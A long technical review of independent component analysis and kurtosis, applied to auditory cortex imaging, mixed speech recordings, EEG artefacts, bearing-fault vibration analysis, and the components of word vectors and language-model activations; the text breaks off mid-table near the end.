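The right-hand side describes the same data with two different components. One responds to both speech and music, while the other rises for speech and falls for music. Both descriptions explain the same amount of variance, so explained variance can't be used to choose between them. With six components, there are 15 rotation angles to choose.

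The method has to use the shape of the weights to distinguish separate speech and music components from blends of the two. If the speech and music weights are independent and equally heavy-tailed, each of the two blends has half their excess kurtosis, so the search would select the separate components. Norman-Haignere and colleagues suggest an anatomical reason to trust this choice. Neurons with similar responses tend to lie close together, so each population contributes strongly to only a small share of the voxels, which makes its weights skewed and heavy-tailed. By the same reasoning, the method may blend populations that are spread more evenly through the cortex.

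Some evidence suggests that this rotation is not arbitrary. A second algorithm assumed that the weights follow Gamma distributions, which are always skewed and heavy-tailed, and didn't require the weights to be uncorrelated. It returned very similar components. The first algorithm could have found weights with light tails, but it found heavy tails, and data not used in the search confirmed this result.

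But heavy tails alone would be weak support, because some voxels respond more strongly than others to every sound. This could make the weights heavy-tailed in every direction, as varying contrast does in photographs. A direct check would be to compare the speech and music selectivity of the chosen components with that of the unrotated principal components and of random rotations. The main text of the 2015 article does not include this comparison.

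The response profiles are better evidence. The rotation used only the distribution of weights over voxels, yet the music component's response was high for music and low for almost everything else. A random rotation would usually mix this profile with the other five.

### How clear music is in single voxels

The rotation matters more for music than for speech, because speech selectivity is already clear in single voxels. Earlier studies, including unpublished work by the McDermott Lab, had found little clear evidence of selectivity for music.

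Norman-Haignere and colleagues picked the 10% of voxels that most reliably preferred music and measured them again in separate scans. The voxels' responses fell off gradually from music to other sounds. Acoustic measures explained about as much of these responses as category labels did, and scrambling the music reduced them only slightly.

Overlap between components can explain this. The speech component had 70% of the total weight in the voxels where its weights were most significant. The music component had only 49% in the corresponding voxels for music, and the pitch component had another 20%. A voxel that mixes the music and pitch components responds to music but also to other sounds with pitch. Someone who looked only at single voxels could reasonably conclude that the region processes pitch and has no special response to music.

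### Synthetic sounds with the same acoustics

Speech and music also differ from other sounds in simple acoustic ways. Speech, for example, gets louder and softer at roughly the rate of its syllables. A neuron tuned to that rate would respond more to speech than to most other sounds, even if it responded equally to noise with the same rhythm. Statistical controls for acoustics can't fully separate a response to speech or music itself from a response to its acoustic properties when the two occur together in nearly all natural sounds.

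Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, separated the acoustic features of speech and music from their larger structure by making new sounds. They started with noise and adjusted it repeatedly until its features matched those of a natural sound in a standard model of hearing. The model first splits sound into frequencies, as the inner ear does, then measures how quickly the energy varies over time and across frequencies. Each feature had to take the same distribution of values over the whole recording as in the natural sound, but not in the same order. Synthetic speech therefore has the right frequencies and rates of change but no recognisable syllables, and synthetic music has no melody.

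If the model describes a voxel correctly, the voxel should respond equally to a natural sound and its synthetic version. Norman-Haignere and McDermott tested this with 36 natural sounds and measured the difference in responses on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). An example voxel in primary auditory cortex scored 0.10, about the same as the difference between two measurements of the same sounds. A voxel outside primary cortex scored 0.73 and responded much less to the synthetic versions. The difference was larger outside primary cortex in every person and both hemispheres.

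The speech and music components from 2015 also responded more to natural speech and music than to the synthetic versions. This rules out the most obvious acoustic explanation, so the components' names remain plausible, but they could still be responding to a more complex acoustic feature, such as the harmonies in music or the structure of syllables.

Musical training doesn't explain the music response either. The ten original listeners had no formal training in the five years before the scan, though they may have had lessons earlier. But *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex* (Landemard, Bimbard and colleagues, 2021) cites later work in which people without any training showed a similar preference for music outside primary cortex.

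### Recordings from electrodes on the brain

Electrodes placed on the brain for medical reasons record from much smaller areas than scans usually can, and they track how activity changes during each sound. In *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022) played the same 165 sounds to 15 patients and analysed 272 electrodes. Their new decomposition required responses and weights to be zero or positive, and favoured responses that were sparse and smooth over time. Ten of its components were particularly reliable.

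Two components responded almost only to speech, at different moments within each utterance. Another responded strongly to music, with or without singing, and moderately to speech. Norman-Haignere and colleagues suggest that the method may not have fully separated speech from music in this component because few electrodes covered the area where music selectivity is strongest.

Another component responded to all music that contained singing and hardly at all to speech or instrumental music. Its response to song was greater than its responses to speech and instrumental music combined, so it can't be just a speech response plus a music response. Some individual electrodes showed the same preference without any decomposition.

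These results are stronger evidence for the categories than for the value of searching for heavy tails. The main findings also appeared with a simpler method that required only non-negative responses and weights. Norman-Haignere and colleagues then dropped the statistical assumptions and used the labels to look for weighted sums of electrodes that responded only to speech, music or song. This worked on sounds left out of the fitting. Assuming sparsity therefore mainly helps to find the categories without labels.

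*Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks*, which used recordings from 18 patients, found that speech and music shared most of the regions it examined in high-frequency activity. But it counted a region as selective in a patient only if every channel there responded selectively to the same category, so a region with some channels selective for speech and others for music would count as shared. The finding is a good argument against calling a whole region "the music area", but it doesn't rule out separate populations within one region.

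### The same sounds in ferrets

Landemard and colleagues repeated the comparison of natural and synthetic sounds, this time in ferrets. They measured blood flow with ultrasound, in voxels more than a thousand times smaller than those in the human scans. The sounds included the 36 natural ones from the human study, their synthetic versions and some ferret calls. As in the human work, they described each voxel's response as a weighted sum of a few response profiles. They could distinguish about eight profiles before the analysis began to fit noise.

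All eight ferret components followed the sounds' frequency and rates of change. Two matched the high- and low-frequency areas of the ferret's auditory cortex, much like the first two human components. One responded more to speech than to other natural sounds, and anyone who looked only at its strongest responses would probably have called it a speech component.

But this component responded just as strongly to the synthetic speech. It was tuned to frequencies and rates of change that are common in speech, and the syllables made no difference. The other components also responded almost equally to natural and synthetic sounds, so none showed the selectivity for speech or music found in people. Landemard and colleagues acknowledge that if they had used only natural sounds, they might have concluded that humans and ferrets had the same kind of response to speech.

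Ferrets may have no reason to develop special responses to human sounds, so Landemard and colleagues ran a second experiment with 30 ferret calls, 14 speech sounds and 16 pieces of music. The responses to natural and synthetic calls still matched closely throughout auditory cortex. One ferret moved more when it heard the natural calls, so at least that animal could hear the difference. The difference might be encoded in the fine timing of neural activity, which ultrasound can't detect.

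The ferrets lacked the speech- and music-selective components found in humans, which makes it less likely that the sounds or the method alone produced the human result. The ferret data also show that a component can match a category in the sounds even when the brain represents only their acoustics.

### How far the categories depend on the choice of sounds

The experimenters' choice of sounds still limits what a decomposition can find. Norman-Haignere and colleagues began with 280 recordings, removed those that listeners found hard to recognise and kept the 160 that people reported hearing most often. They then added five clips of foreign speech. The resulting set is a reasonable sample of what the people surveyed hear in everyday life, but it contains many examples of speech and music and only a few of most other kinds of sound.

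The imbalance affects the first step of the method, which keeps the directions with the most variance. Suppose a population of neurons responds only to one category, which makes up a share p of the sounds. The variance of its response is then proportional to p(1 − p), so a category with 30 of the 165 sounds produces about 25 times as much variance as a category with a single sound. A population that responded only to barking dogs could be as tightly clustered as the speech population and still be discarded with the noise before the rotation.

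Norman-Haignere and colleagues repeated the analysis on random sets of 100 sounds, and the response profiles typically correlated above 0.95 with the originals, so the result doesn't depend on a few particular recordings. But a random subset has roughly the same mix of categories as the full set, so this doesn't test what would happen with fewer songs and more bird sounds. They also caution that the six components are not a count of the dimensions in auditory cortex, since the number depends on the sounds, the noise and the scanner's resolution. The song component appeared in electrode data for the same 165 sounds, so the scans had missed at least one category already in the set.

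## Recorded signals: mixed speakers, EEG artefacts and machine faults

Researchers can't check the speech and music components against the true neural populations in auditory cortex, because nobody knows what those populations are. Engineers can often check their components directly. They can mix separate voice recordings and compare each component with the original, or take a suspect bearing apart and look for the crack. Components of scalp signals can be partly checked using physics, because a single active patch of brain produces a characteristic pattern across the electrodes.

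### Separating mixed voices

A microphone records speech as rapid swings of air pressure around zero. The swings are large during a stressed vowel, smaller during most consonants, and close to zero in the gaps between phrases. Speech is therefore roughly a scale mixture whose variance is the loudness at each moment. If someone talks half the time at a constant loudness, and the swings are Gaussian while they talk, the recording has an excess kurtosis of 3, the same as a Laplace distribution. Changes in loudness while they talk raise the kurtosis further.

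In photographs, varying contrast gives every direction heavy tails, so the tails are a poor guide to the right directions. Voices are easier to separate because speakers pause at different times. Suppose two people each talk half the time, independently. Each voice has an excess kurtosis of 3, but an equal mixture of the two has only 1.5, so a search can tell the voices from the mixture. If the two always spoke and paused together, every mixture would also have an excess kurtosis of 3, and the search could not tell them apart from the voices.

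In *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation*, Bell and Sejnowski tested the algorithm they later applied to photographs. They mixed five three-second speech recordings on a computer, using random weights between 0.2 and 4, and every mixture was incomprehensible. They then fed the algorithm about 500,000 randomly chosen moments, so each of the 24,000 moments in the recordings came up about 20 times.

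On average, 95% of each output came from a single recording, and each output carried a different one. The remaining interference was inaudible. If the recordings were equally loud, the published weights imply that interference made up at most about 0.2% of each output's power. The algorithm also separated ten recordings, whereas an earlier network by Jutten and Hérault did not converge on the same data with more than two recordings. Bell and Sejnowski published the full account in *An information-maximization approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution* (1995).

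The five recordings came from only three people, so at least two outputs carried the same person's voice. The algorithm separated signals that varied independently, and these need not correspond to different people, so counting one person per component would have given too many.

The method would fail if the sources were two steady Gaussian hisses, because whitening turns them into a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. If one hiss is lower in pitch than the other, algorithms such as SOBI (second-order blind identification) can still separate them. These algorithms use correlations between neighbouring moments, so they don't need the sources to be non-Gaussian.

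Real rooms cause a different problem because sound takes time to reach each microphone. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge that mixing recordings on a computer is not equivalent to placing microphones around a room. At their sampling rate of 8,000 values per second, sound travels about 4 centimetres between samples, so a microphone 30 centimetres further from a speaker records the voice about seven samples later. Echoes off the walls add many more delayed copies. A single weight for each speaker and microphone can't represent these delays.

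In *Blind Separation of Multiple Speakers in a Multipath Environment*, Lambert and Bell extended the method by replacing each weight with a filter, a list of weights for successive delays. If echoes last 0.3 seconds, a filter at the same sampling rate needs up to 2,400 weights. Echoes also weaken the statistical signal, because a sum of many delayed copies of a voice is closer to Gaussian than the voice itself.

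The method fails when there are more speakers than microphones, even without echoes. With two microphones, only the ratio of their weights can be adjusted, and any given ratio can cancel only one voice, so if three people are talking, the other two stay mixed. Separating them requires information that a weighted sum can't use, such as which frequencies each voice occupies at each moment.

### Artefacts in scalp recordings

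Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Electric fields spread through the head almost instantly, so each electrode records a weighted sum of simultaneous signals, with no echoes. EEG therefore suits ICA much better than sound recordings made in a room do.

EEG picks up many signals from outside the brain. In *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*, Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012) list blinks, other eye movements, scalp and neck muscles, the heartbeat and loose electrodes among the artefacts that ICA separates well. Each has a fairly fixed pattern across the electrodes. Extreme movements produce irregular patterns that no single component can capture, so Delorme and colleagues advise removing those stretches of the recording before running ICA.

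Muscle activity can also lack a fixed pattern. *ICA-S3M* calls it the most difficult artefact, partly because its frequencies run from below 10 Hz to above 200 Hz. These overlap with most of the range EEG researchers study, roughly 0.5 to 35 Hz, so filtering by frequency doesn't solve the problem either.

In EEG, high kurtosis often indicates an artefact. Someone who blinks 15 times a minute, for 0.3 seconds each time, is blinking 7.5% of the time. An on–off signal that is on for 7.5% of the time has an excess kurtosis of 8.4. A steady brain rhythm looks more like a sine wave, which has an excess kurtosis of −1.5. A search for heavy tails would therefore rank the blinks first and the rhythm near the bottom, although the rhythm is usually what the researcher wants to study. *Hybrid ICA—Regression* uses this difference to identify eye components, combining high kurtosis with low entropy.

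Many researchers also use kurtosis to discard data before running ICA. In *Effect of Visual Feedback on the Occipital-Parietal-Motor Network in Parkinson’s Disease*, for example, the software removed channels and eight-second stretches whose kurtosis lay five standard deviations from the mean. *Adaptable and Robust EEG Bad Channel Detection Using Local Outlier Factor (LOF)* lists a similar rule among existing methods for finding bad channels.

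The rule works best when few channels are faulty. Suppose 3 of 71 channels have the same very high kurtosis and the other 68 all have the same ordinary value. The three faulty channels raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so each lies only 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule keeps them all. With two faulty channels, each lies 5.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule removes both.

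*Optimizing EEG ICA decomposition with data cleaning in stationary and mobile experiments* (Klug, Berg and Gramann, 2024) describes removing artefacts before ICA as standard practice. Analysts therefore discard some of the most extreme values, then search the rest for non-Gaussian components. Otherwise, a single violent jolt could take up a component of its own, like the spikes that ICA finds in noise. This practice also means that EEG researchers don't treat a heavy tail as a sign of meaning.

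### Do the components come from single places in the brain?

After removing the artefacts, researchers want each remaining component to come from one place in the brain. Neurons in a small patch of cortex often act together, and from a distance their combined electric field resembles that of a dipole, a single small current with a position and a direction. Delorme and colleagues therefore fitted a dipole to each component's map across the electrodes. They called a map near-dipolar if the best-fitting dipole left less than a set share of the map's variance unexplained, usually 5% or 10%.

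This is a good test of meaning because the algorithms had no information about where the electrodes were or how currents spread through the head. Delorme and colleagues ran 22 algorithms on recordings from 13 people doing a memory task. Each recording had 71 channels and about 300,000 time points. They also measured how much each algorithm reduced the mutual information between channels. The table gives some of the results at the 10% threshold.

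| Algorithm | Mutual information removed (kbit/s) | Near-dipolar components |
|---|---|---|
| AMICA | 43.12 | 48.6% |
| Extended Infomax | 43.02 | 43.8% |
| FastICA | 42.71 | 35.5% |
| SOBI | 42.51 | 24.5% |
| Sphering (symmetric whitening) | 42.34 | 87.0% |
| Principal component analysis | 41.86 | 4.4% |
| SONS | 41.76 | 37.5% |
| ERICA | 38.78 | 39.7% |

AMICA, the most successful ICA algorithm, learns the shape of each source's distribution along with the mixing weights, rather than simply looking for heavy tails (Huberty and O'Reilly, 2026, *AMICA-Python*). On average, about 34 of its 71 components were near-dipolar, compared with 3 for principal component analysis, although principal component analysis removed 97% as much mutual information as AMICA. The choice of rotation also added little independence in image patches, where it was hard to show that the small gain mattered. In EEG,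 dipolarity provides a physical test, and the resulting components differ greatly on it.

The test can mislead when applied to sphering, which returns one component centred on each electrode. A map like that always resembles the map of a dipole just below the electrode, so its 87% result follows from how the method works and doesn't show that the brain has a source under each electrode.

Across 18 of the algorithms, those that removed more mutual information, making the components more independent, also returned more near-dipolar components (R² = 0.96 at the 5% threshold). Delorme and colleagues consider this compatible with the idea that many independent EEG components each come from a single patch of cortex.

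But the high R² depends on which algorithms are included. Besides sphering, Delorme and colleagues left out SONS, ERICA and eeA because they removed less mutual information than sphering did, but kept six others that also removed less, including principal component analysis. In their published figures for the 10% threshold, R² is 0.93 for the 18 algorithms they kept and 0.02 with the three added back. They suggest that the three algorithms' default settings may not have suited the data. Even so, each of the three found far more near-dipolar components than principal component analysis, and two found more than FastICA, so an algorithm can return plausible maps without removing much mutual information overall.

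The choice of participants may have mattered too. Delorme and colleagues chose 14 of 23 people partly by how good their ICA results looked, taking seven with better results and seven with poorer ones. They then dropped one person for whom every algorithm did badly. Within single recordings, the link was weaker but fairly consistent, with an average R² of 0.64 and a positive slope in 12 of the 13.

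Huberty and O'Reilly repeated the analysis with their own version of AMICA and got almost the same result. About 29% of its components were near-dipolar at the 5% threshold, compared with 30% for the original program, and adding the new results changed R² only from 0.964 to 0.962. They used the same 13 recordings and 18 algorithms, so their work confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the result holds for other people or other algorithms.

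A muscle, an eye or a single noisy electrode can also produce a near-dipolar component, so AMICA's 48.6% is not the share of components that come from the brain. To identify the brain sources, researchers also look at where the dipole lies, which frequencies the component contains and how it changes over time.

### Listening for a damaged bearing

In a rotating machine, the spikes may be what the engineer is looking for. If the track of a ball bearing has a small crack, each ball that rolls over it produces a knock and makes the metal ring briefly. The ringing usually has a high frequency, often thousands of cycles per second, while the knocks repeat much more slowly. Engineers can calculate the rate of the knocks in advance for each kind of fault from the shaft speed and bearing dimensions.

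Gears, pumps and other parts often drown out the knocks in the raw vibration. Spectral kurtosis is a way to find a frequency band where the knocks stand out. It splits the signal into bands, measures the strength of each band at successive moments and calculates the kurtosis of each band's values. The kurtosis is high for a band that is quiet except for short bursts and low for one full of steady noise. *Relationship between kurtosis and envelope based indexes* credits Dwyer with spectral kurtosis, and Antoni and Randall with developing it into the kurtogram.

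The kurtogram also varies the width of the band. A wide band lets in more noise, but a narrow one responds slowly and smears the knocks together. A band 10 Hz wide, for instance, takes about a tenth of a second to respond, so it would merge knocks 80 milliseconds apart. The method assumes that each type of transient has a best combination of frequency and bandwidth, the one that maximises kurtosis (Antoni, 2024, *Fast Kurtogram*). Antoni's fast version, first published in 2007, searches a fine grid of these combinations with little computation.

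Engineers then keep only the chosen band, trace the outline of its bursts (the envelope) and measure how often they repeat. *A crayfish-optimized wavelet filter and its application to fault diagnosis* (2025) reports that, on a defective bearing, the fast kurtogram raised the kurtosis and the signal-to-noise ratio, and the envelope showed the fault frequency, 12.6 Hz, and its multiples. The envelope also showed other frequencies that could confuse a diagnosis. The right peak could be identified from the known fault frequency, but not from the kurtosis of the band.

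### When kurtosis misses the fault

Kurtosis tends to be higher when spikes are rare, but a damaged bearing knocks repeatedly. In a long and otherwise silent recording, one spike gives about ten times the excess kurtosis of ten equal spikes. In a noisy recording, the height of the spikes also matters. One random knock adds as much to the average fourth power as ten knocks from a fault if it is 1.8 times as tall, because 1.8⁴ is about 10. A dropped spanner can therefore produce higher kurtosis than a cracked bearing.

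*Non-negative tensor factorization-based dependence map analysis for local damage detection* (2025) explains that kurtosis is highest when the recording contains impulses that don't repeat. Kurtosis falls as repeating impulses become more frequent, and excess kurtosis vanishes once they overlap.

Kurtosis can fall while a machine gets worse. According to *Acoustic Signal based Non-Contact Ball Bearing Fault Diagnosis Using Adaptive Wavelet Denoising* (2021), it rises clearly when a fault begins, then decreases and stays relatively stable in the later stages. Suppose the vibration consists of bursts of Gaussian noise separated by silence. If the bursts fill 5% of the time, the excess kurtosis is 57. If they fill 25%, it is 9, and if the noise never stops, it is zero. An engineer who checked only kurtosis could mistake a badly worn bearing for a healthy one. The overall strength of the vibration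 would keep rising, which is one reason to measure both.

Grzesiek, Witulska and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic framework for the identification and statistical quantification of impulsivity*, measured how much the background signal affects the detection of impulses. They simulated one-second vibration signals from a healthy machine and added up to 25 random impulses as disturbances. Their score is the probability that a measure correctly ranks a signal with added impulses against one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In Gaussian noise, kurtosis scored 0.988 on average and overall signal strength scored 0.866.

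They then made the healthy machine produce ten ringing bursts a second, as a compressor might. The score for kurtosis fell to 0.796, and to 0.630 for the weaker impulses. The bursts give the healthy signal an excess kurtosis of about 3.6 by calculation, so a heavy tail no longer indicates a fault. Skewness scored higher, at 0.840, because the impulses made the distribution lopsided. It would probably help less with knocks that push the signal in both directions.

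Minimum entropy deconvolution can make the problem worse. It adjusts a filter to maximise the output's kurtosis, rather than choosing a frequency band, in order to undo the ringing and recover the sharp knocks that caused it. This is in effect projection pursuit with successive stretches of the signal as the data points, and it can overfit in the same way. When applied to 10,000 values of pure noise, a filter with 200 weights can create a single spike that gives the output an excess kurtosis of about 4.

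In *Vibration Signal-Based Fault Detection for Rotating Machines*, McDonald (2011) notes that the method tends to recover a single impulse, although many faults produce a regular series of them. When McDonald applied it to a steam turbine with suspected rubbing between its moving and fixed parts, false impulses made the kurtosis of the output a poor indicator of the fault.

### Adding the rhythm of the fault

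McDonald's remedy is to reward spikes only if they repeat after a known period T. For an output y, the simplest version of this measure, called correlated kurtosis, is

Σ (yₜ · yₜ₋T)² / (Σ yₜ²)²

The product is large only if the signal is large both at one moment and one period earlier, so a lone spike scores zero, however tall it is. For k equal spikes spaced T apart, the formula gives (k − 1)/k², which is 0.25 for two spikes and 0.09 for ten. Because this version still scores a short series higher than a long one, McDonald also used versions that multiply the values at more successive periods. On vibration from a gear with a chipped tooth, the versions with three and five shifts usually detected the fault significantly better than the other methods.

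This remedy needs a roughly correct period, so it requires knowing the machine's speed and which fault to look for. Jia, Lei and colleagues combined correlated kurtosis, which brings out the repeating knocks, with spectral kurtosis, which finds their frequency band.

The Autogram does not need a known period. It compares the squared envelope of each band with delayed copies of itself, then takes the kurtosis of the result. Repeating knocks line up whenever the delay is a multiple of their period, while a single knock lines up only at zero delay. *Fast Computation of the Autogram* adapts the method for continuous monitoring. *Applications of robust statistics for cyclostationarity detection in non-Gaussian signals* (2025) examines how to detect such periodic behaviour when the background is also heavy-tailed. Robust statistics help because they limit the influence of extreme values.

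Another option is to replace kurtosis with a measure that depends less on the single largest value. *Rolling element bearing fault identification* (2020) used the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to design filters for bearing signals, and found that it worked better than measures based on kurtosis. In the simulations by Grzesiek and colleagues, however, the Gini index was poor at detecting a few random impulses in Gaussian noise. These results are compatible, because a measure that barely responds to a few random impulses is also less likely to give a false sign of bearing damage when they occur.

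Grzesiek and colleagues also compare each signal with a recording of the same machine in normal operation. They repeatedly draw pairs of samples from the healthy recording to learn how much a measure varies by chance, and flag a new signal only if the measure differs by more than that. If the healthy machine has a regular cycle, they draw whole blocks to preserve the cycle. Even with this baseline, kurtosis raised many false alarms in signals with no added impulses, though the apparent changes were small. They suggest using kurtosis alongside a measure that first establishes whether anything has changed.

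Kurtosis can't distinguish whether a sharp spike in a recording comes from a spoken consonant, a loose electrode or a cracked bearing. People who separate voices rely on knowing that the speakers vary independently and that there are enough microphones. EEG researchers know what a blink looks like across the scalp and how a current in the brain spreads to the electrodes. Engineers can often identify a cracked bearing by checking for knocks at the rate that a crack in that part would produce.

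## Independent components of word vectors and language models

In EEG, the physics of how current spreads through the head connects a component to its source. No physical law does this for components of language, but people can read the words that a component responds to most strongly, and researchers can write new sentences to test it.

Static word vectors are the simplest case. Each word gets a list of several hundred numbers, learned from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. "Bank" has the same list whether it means a lender or the side of a river. A single number in the list usually has no clear meaning. ICA replaces these numbers with coordinates along new axes. On a heavy-tailed axis, a few words have values far from those of the rest of the vocabulary.

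### Axes in English word vectors

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023), Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira trained 300-dimensional word vectors on 17 million words of English, whitened them and rotated them with FastICA. The top words on one of the resulting axes included "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", and those on another included "cars" and "ferrari". Many words had large values on only a few axes. For example, "ferrari" had large values on the axes for cars and Italian things, and "sushi" on the axes for dishes and Japanese things.

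To score the axes, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the five words with the highest values on each axis and added an unrelated word, the intruder. They divided the intruder's average distance from the five words by the average distance among the five. A score of 1 means the intruder doesn't stand out. ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.13 for principal component analysis (PCA) and 1.04 for symmetric whitening. The three methods differ only in how they rotate the same whitened word vectors, so the gain comes entirely from the choice of axes.

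Varimax, an older rotation method from factor analysis, scored 1.26. On whitened data, its basic form maximises the total kurtosis of the axes. FastICA used the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, which gives extreme values less weight. Both methods look for axes along which the data have an unusually shaped distribution, and both scored higher than the two rotations that ignore shape. FastICA, which is less sensitive to outliers, scored higher than varimax. Its score also rose with a longer search, from 1.42 after 100 steps to 1.55 after 10,000.

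This test had no human participants. It assumes that similar words have similar vectors, which is generally true, but it evaluates the axes using the same vectors they were derived from.

### The same axes in seven languages

Yamagiwa and colleagues then ran ICA separately on vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, with 50,000 words in each language. To match an English axis with a Spanish one, they correlated the two axes' values over about 12,000 pairs of translated words. They paired the axes greedily, starting with the strongest correlation.

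Many ICA axes had clear counterparts in all seven languages, including axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. Choosing the best matches from 90,000 correlations would produce some agreement by chance, but PCA axes matched much less well under the same procedure. ICA axes also matched across different kinds of model, including some trained on images.

A harder test is to match the axes of two languages, then translate each word as its nearest neighbour in the other language. The table gives the average translation accuracy from English into five European languages. For the last column, Yamagiwa and colleagues first distorted each language's vectors with a different random rotation and stretching.

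| Method | Original vectors | Distorted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Procrustes (rotation only) | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Least squares and Procrustes learn a complete transformation from known translations, whereas ICA uses them only to pair up its axes. The distortion hardly affects ICA because whitening undoes the stretching, and ICA then finds the same non-Gaussian directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe ICA's results as comparable to those of the supervised methods, which is fair for Procrustes on distorted vectors. On the original vectors, however, ICA translated only one word in five correctly.

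An axis that recurs in seven separately trained tables is very unlikely to be due to chance in one sample. But the languages may share an axis for first names because people everywhere write about each other by name, so the match could reflect the topics of the texts as much as any universal way of dividing up meaning.

### Asking people to find the intruder

In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2024) asked people to find the word that didn't belong in a group of five. They trained word vectors of 512 numbers, mostly on news and parliamentary proceedings, and split them into 512 independent components. Each question showed the four most extreme words at one end of a component, plus an intruder from the top words of another component. Three annotators answered questions about both ends of every component, 1,024 in all. Musil and Mareček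 later gave similar questions to two language models. The table shows how often each judge found the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Judge | Original dimensions | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | not tested | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | not tested | 51% |

A score of 42% is better than it sounds, because most components have a recognisable theme at one end only. Musil and Mareček therefore put the highest possible score at about 50%, though lucky guesses at the other end would raise it to 60%. If people always find the intruder when there is a theme and guess otherwise, a score of 42% implies that about 54% of the components have a theme. The same calculation gives about 27% for the original dimensions. Musil and Mareček conclude that most components are interpretable, but the human answers support this only narrowly.

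A component's shape gave some indication of whether it was interpretable. For about 361 of the 512 components, most of the words that had their largest value on that component were at the same end. Musil and Mareček suggest that these one-sided components carry meaning and the rest mostly contain noise. GPT-3.5 also found the intruder more often for components on which more words had their largest value (r = 0.65).

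Many of the themes were narrower than the concepts a person would list. Years, percentages and basketball scores each had their own component, and another responded to the surnames of famous people called David. Broader themes could be combined; for example, multiplying a component for sound by one for animals gave the highest values to words such as "growl", "barking" and "purr".

Both studies applied the same test to ICA axes and to axes chosen without regard to the shape of their distributions, and the ICA axes did better each time. This is the right comparison for testing the assumption, but it only compares sets of axes. Neither study reports how the intruder score changes with the kurtosis of individual components.

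### Fitting ICA to a language model

A language model computes a new vector each time a word appears, so "bank" gets a different vector near "river" than near "cashier". In the models considered here, each layer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream. An activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer.

Liu and Han fitted ICA to OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (2019), Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected one million activations at random positions in a varied set of documents. They divided each activation by its length (row normalisation), subtracted the mean, whitened the result and ran FastICA.

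Row normalisation matters because some tokens have extremely large activations. If one activation in 1,000 is 50 times as long as the others, and all of them point in random directions, the formula for scale mixtures gives every direction an excess kurtosis of about 1,500. Row normalisation gives every activation the same length, which reduces that value to about zero. Any heavy tails that remain must come from where the activations point.

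Normalisation also removes any information the model stores in an activation's length. And it can't remove a group of tokens whose activations all point in the same unusual direction, because dividing by length leaves direction unchanged.

Liu and Han mainly tested whether normalisation helps FastICA converge. Every component stabilised in only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers with raw activations, compared with 8 with normalised activations. Relaxing the criterion to 95% of components raised the 8 to 10. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components and ran FastICA again. They labelled only components of normalised data, so it is unclear how normalisation affects the components' meaning. ICA Lens lists this as an open question under *Future projects*.

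Their later release, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, includes all 2,304 components for each of the 26 layers, again with row normalisation. ICA ran for 50 steps on every layer, so the number of steps appears to have been fixed in advance rather than determined by convergence.

### Random directions, SAE directions and components

In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian. The directions of publicly released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had higher kurtosis, and the ICA components had the highest. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its high kurtosis shows only that the search worked. The SAE result is more informative, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations and not to maximise kurtosis. It isn't independent evidence, however, since SAEs are also trained to keep most latents inactive, which favours rare, large values.

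Random directions help check whether every direction in the data has heavy tails, as happens in photographs with varying contrast. The random directions here don't have heavy tails, but row normalisation had already removed one major reason they might. Liu and Han also drew these directions before whitening, so a few high-variance parts of the activations may dominate most of them. Random directions in the whitened data would be a fairer comparison.

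Chance alone can't explain most of the components' kurtosis. In a million points of Gaussian noise, a direction aimed at a single point would have an excess kurtosis of only about 0.6 with GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 5.3 with Gemma's 2,304. Most of the components Liu and Han examined had a kurtosis well above these values. Neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller and chance could produce higher values, but many components had a kurtosis of 50 or more.

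### Naming 150 components

To test whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model, excluding the few that had not stabilised. An expert annotator worked out what activated each component at its stronger end, wrote a label and rated their confidence in it. Of the 150 components, 142 received a usable label and 127 a high-confidence one.

Besides looking at the strongest examples, the annotators wrote sentences that should activate a component and similar ones that should not. For a GPT-2 component labelled "after", the sentence "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" scored 22.4, ignoring the sign. Replacing "after" with "when" reduced the score to 1.0. Another component scored 21.5 on tactical advice for a video game and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. A third scored 16.0 on a formatted reference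 to a research paper and 0.1 on an ordinary sentence containing much the same information.

These are good tests of what a component responds to, but the annotators also used them to revise each label until it fitted. A label could therefore pass partly because the annotator had adjusted it to the test sentences.

A second expert wrote new test sentences for the 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 of the labels supported and 6 partly supported. But this expert had seen the original labels and could replace them with more precise ones, as when "gaming language" became "video-game discourse". The check would have been more convincing if the expert had labelled the components without seeing the original labels, or had chosen the right label from several.

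The first annotators could also see the components' statistics. They began by checking how much context a component needed, and the software displayed its kurtosis. An annotator who expects high-kurtosis components to be meaningful may search harder for a pattern in them.

The biggest gap is that nobody labelled random directions, principal components or SAE latents under the same protocol. Random directions served only as a baseline for kurtosis. A success rate of 142 out of 150 is impressive, but determined annotators might also find usable labels for many other directions. The intruder tests on word vectors did include a comparison with other directions, and even the original dimensions scored above chance.

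Liu and Han published the kurtosis of all 150 components, which allows a partial check within the sample:

| Excess kurtosis | Components | High confidence | Medium or low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
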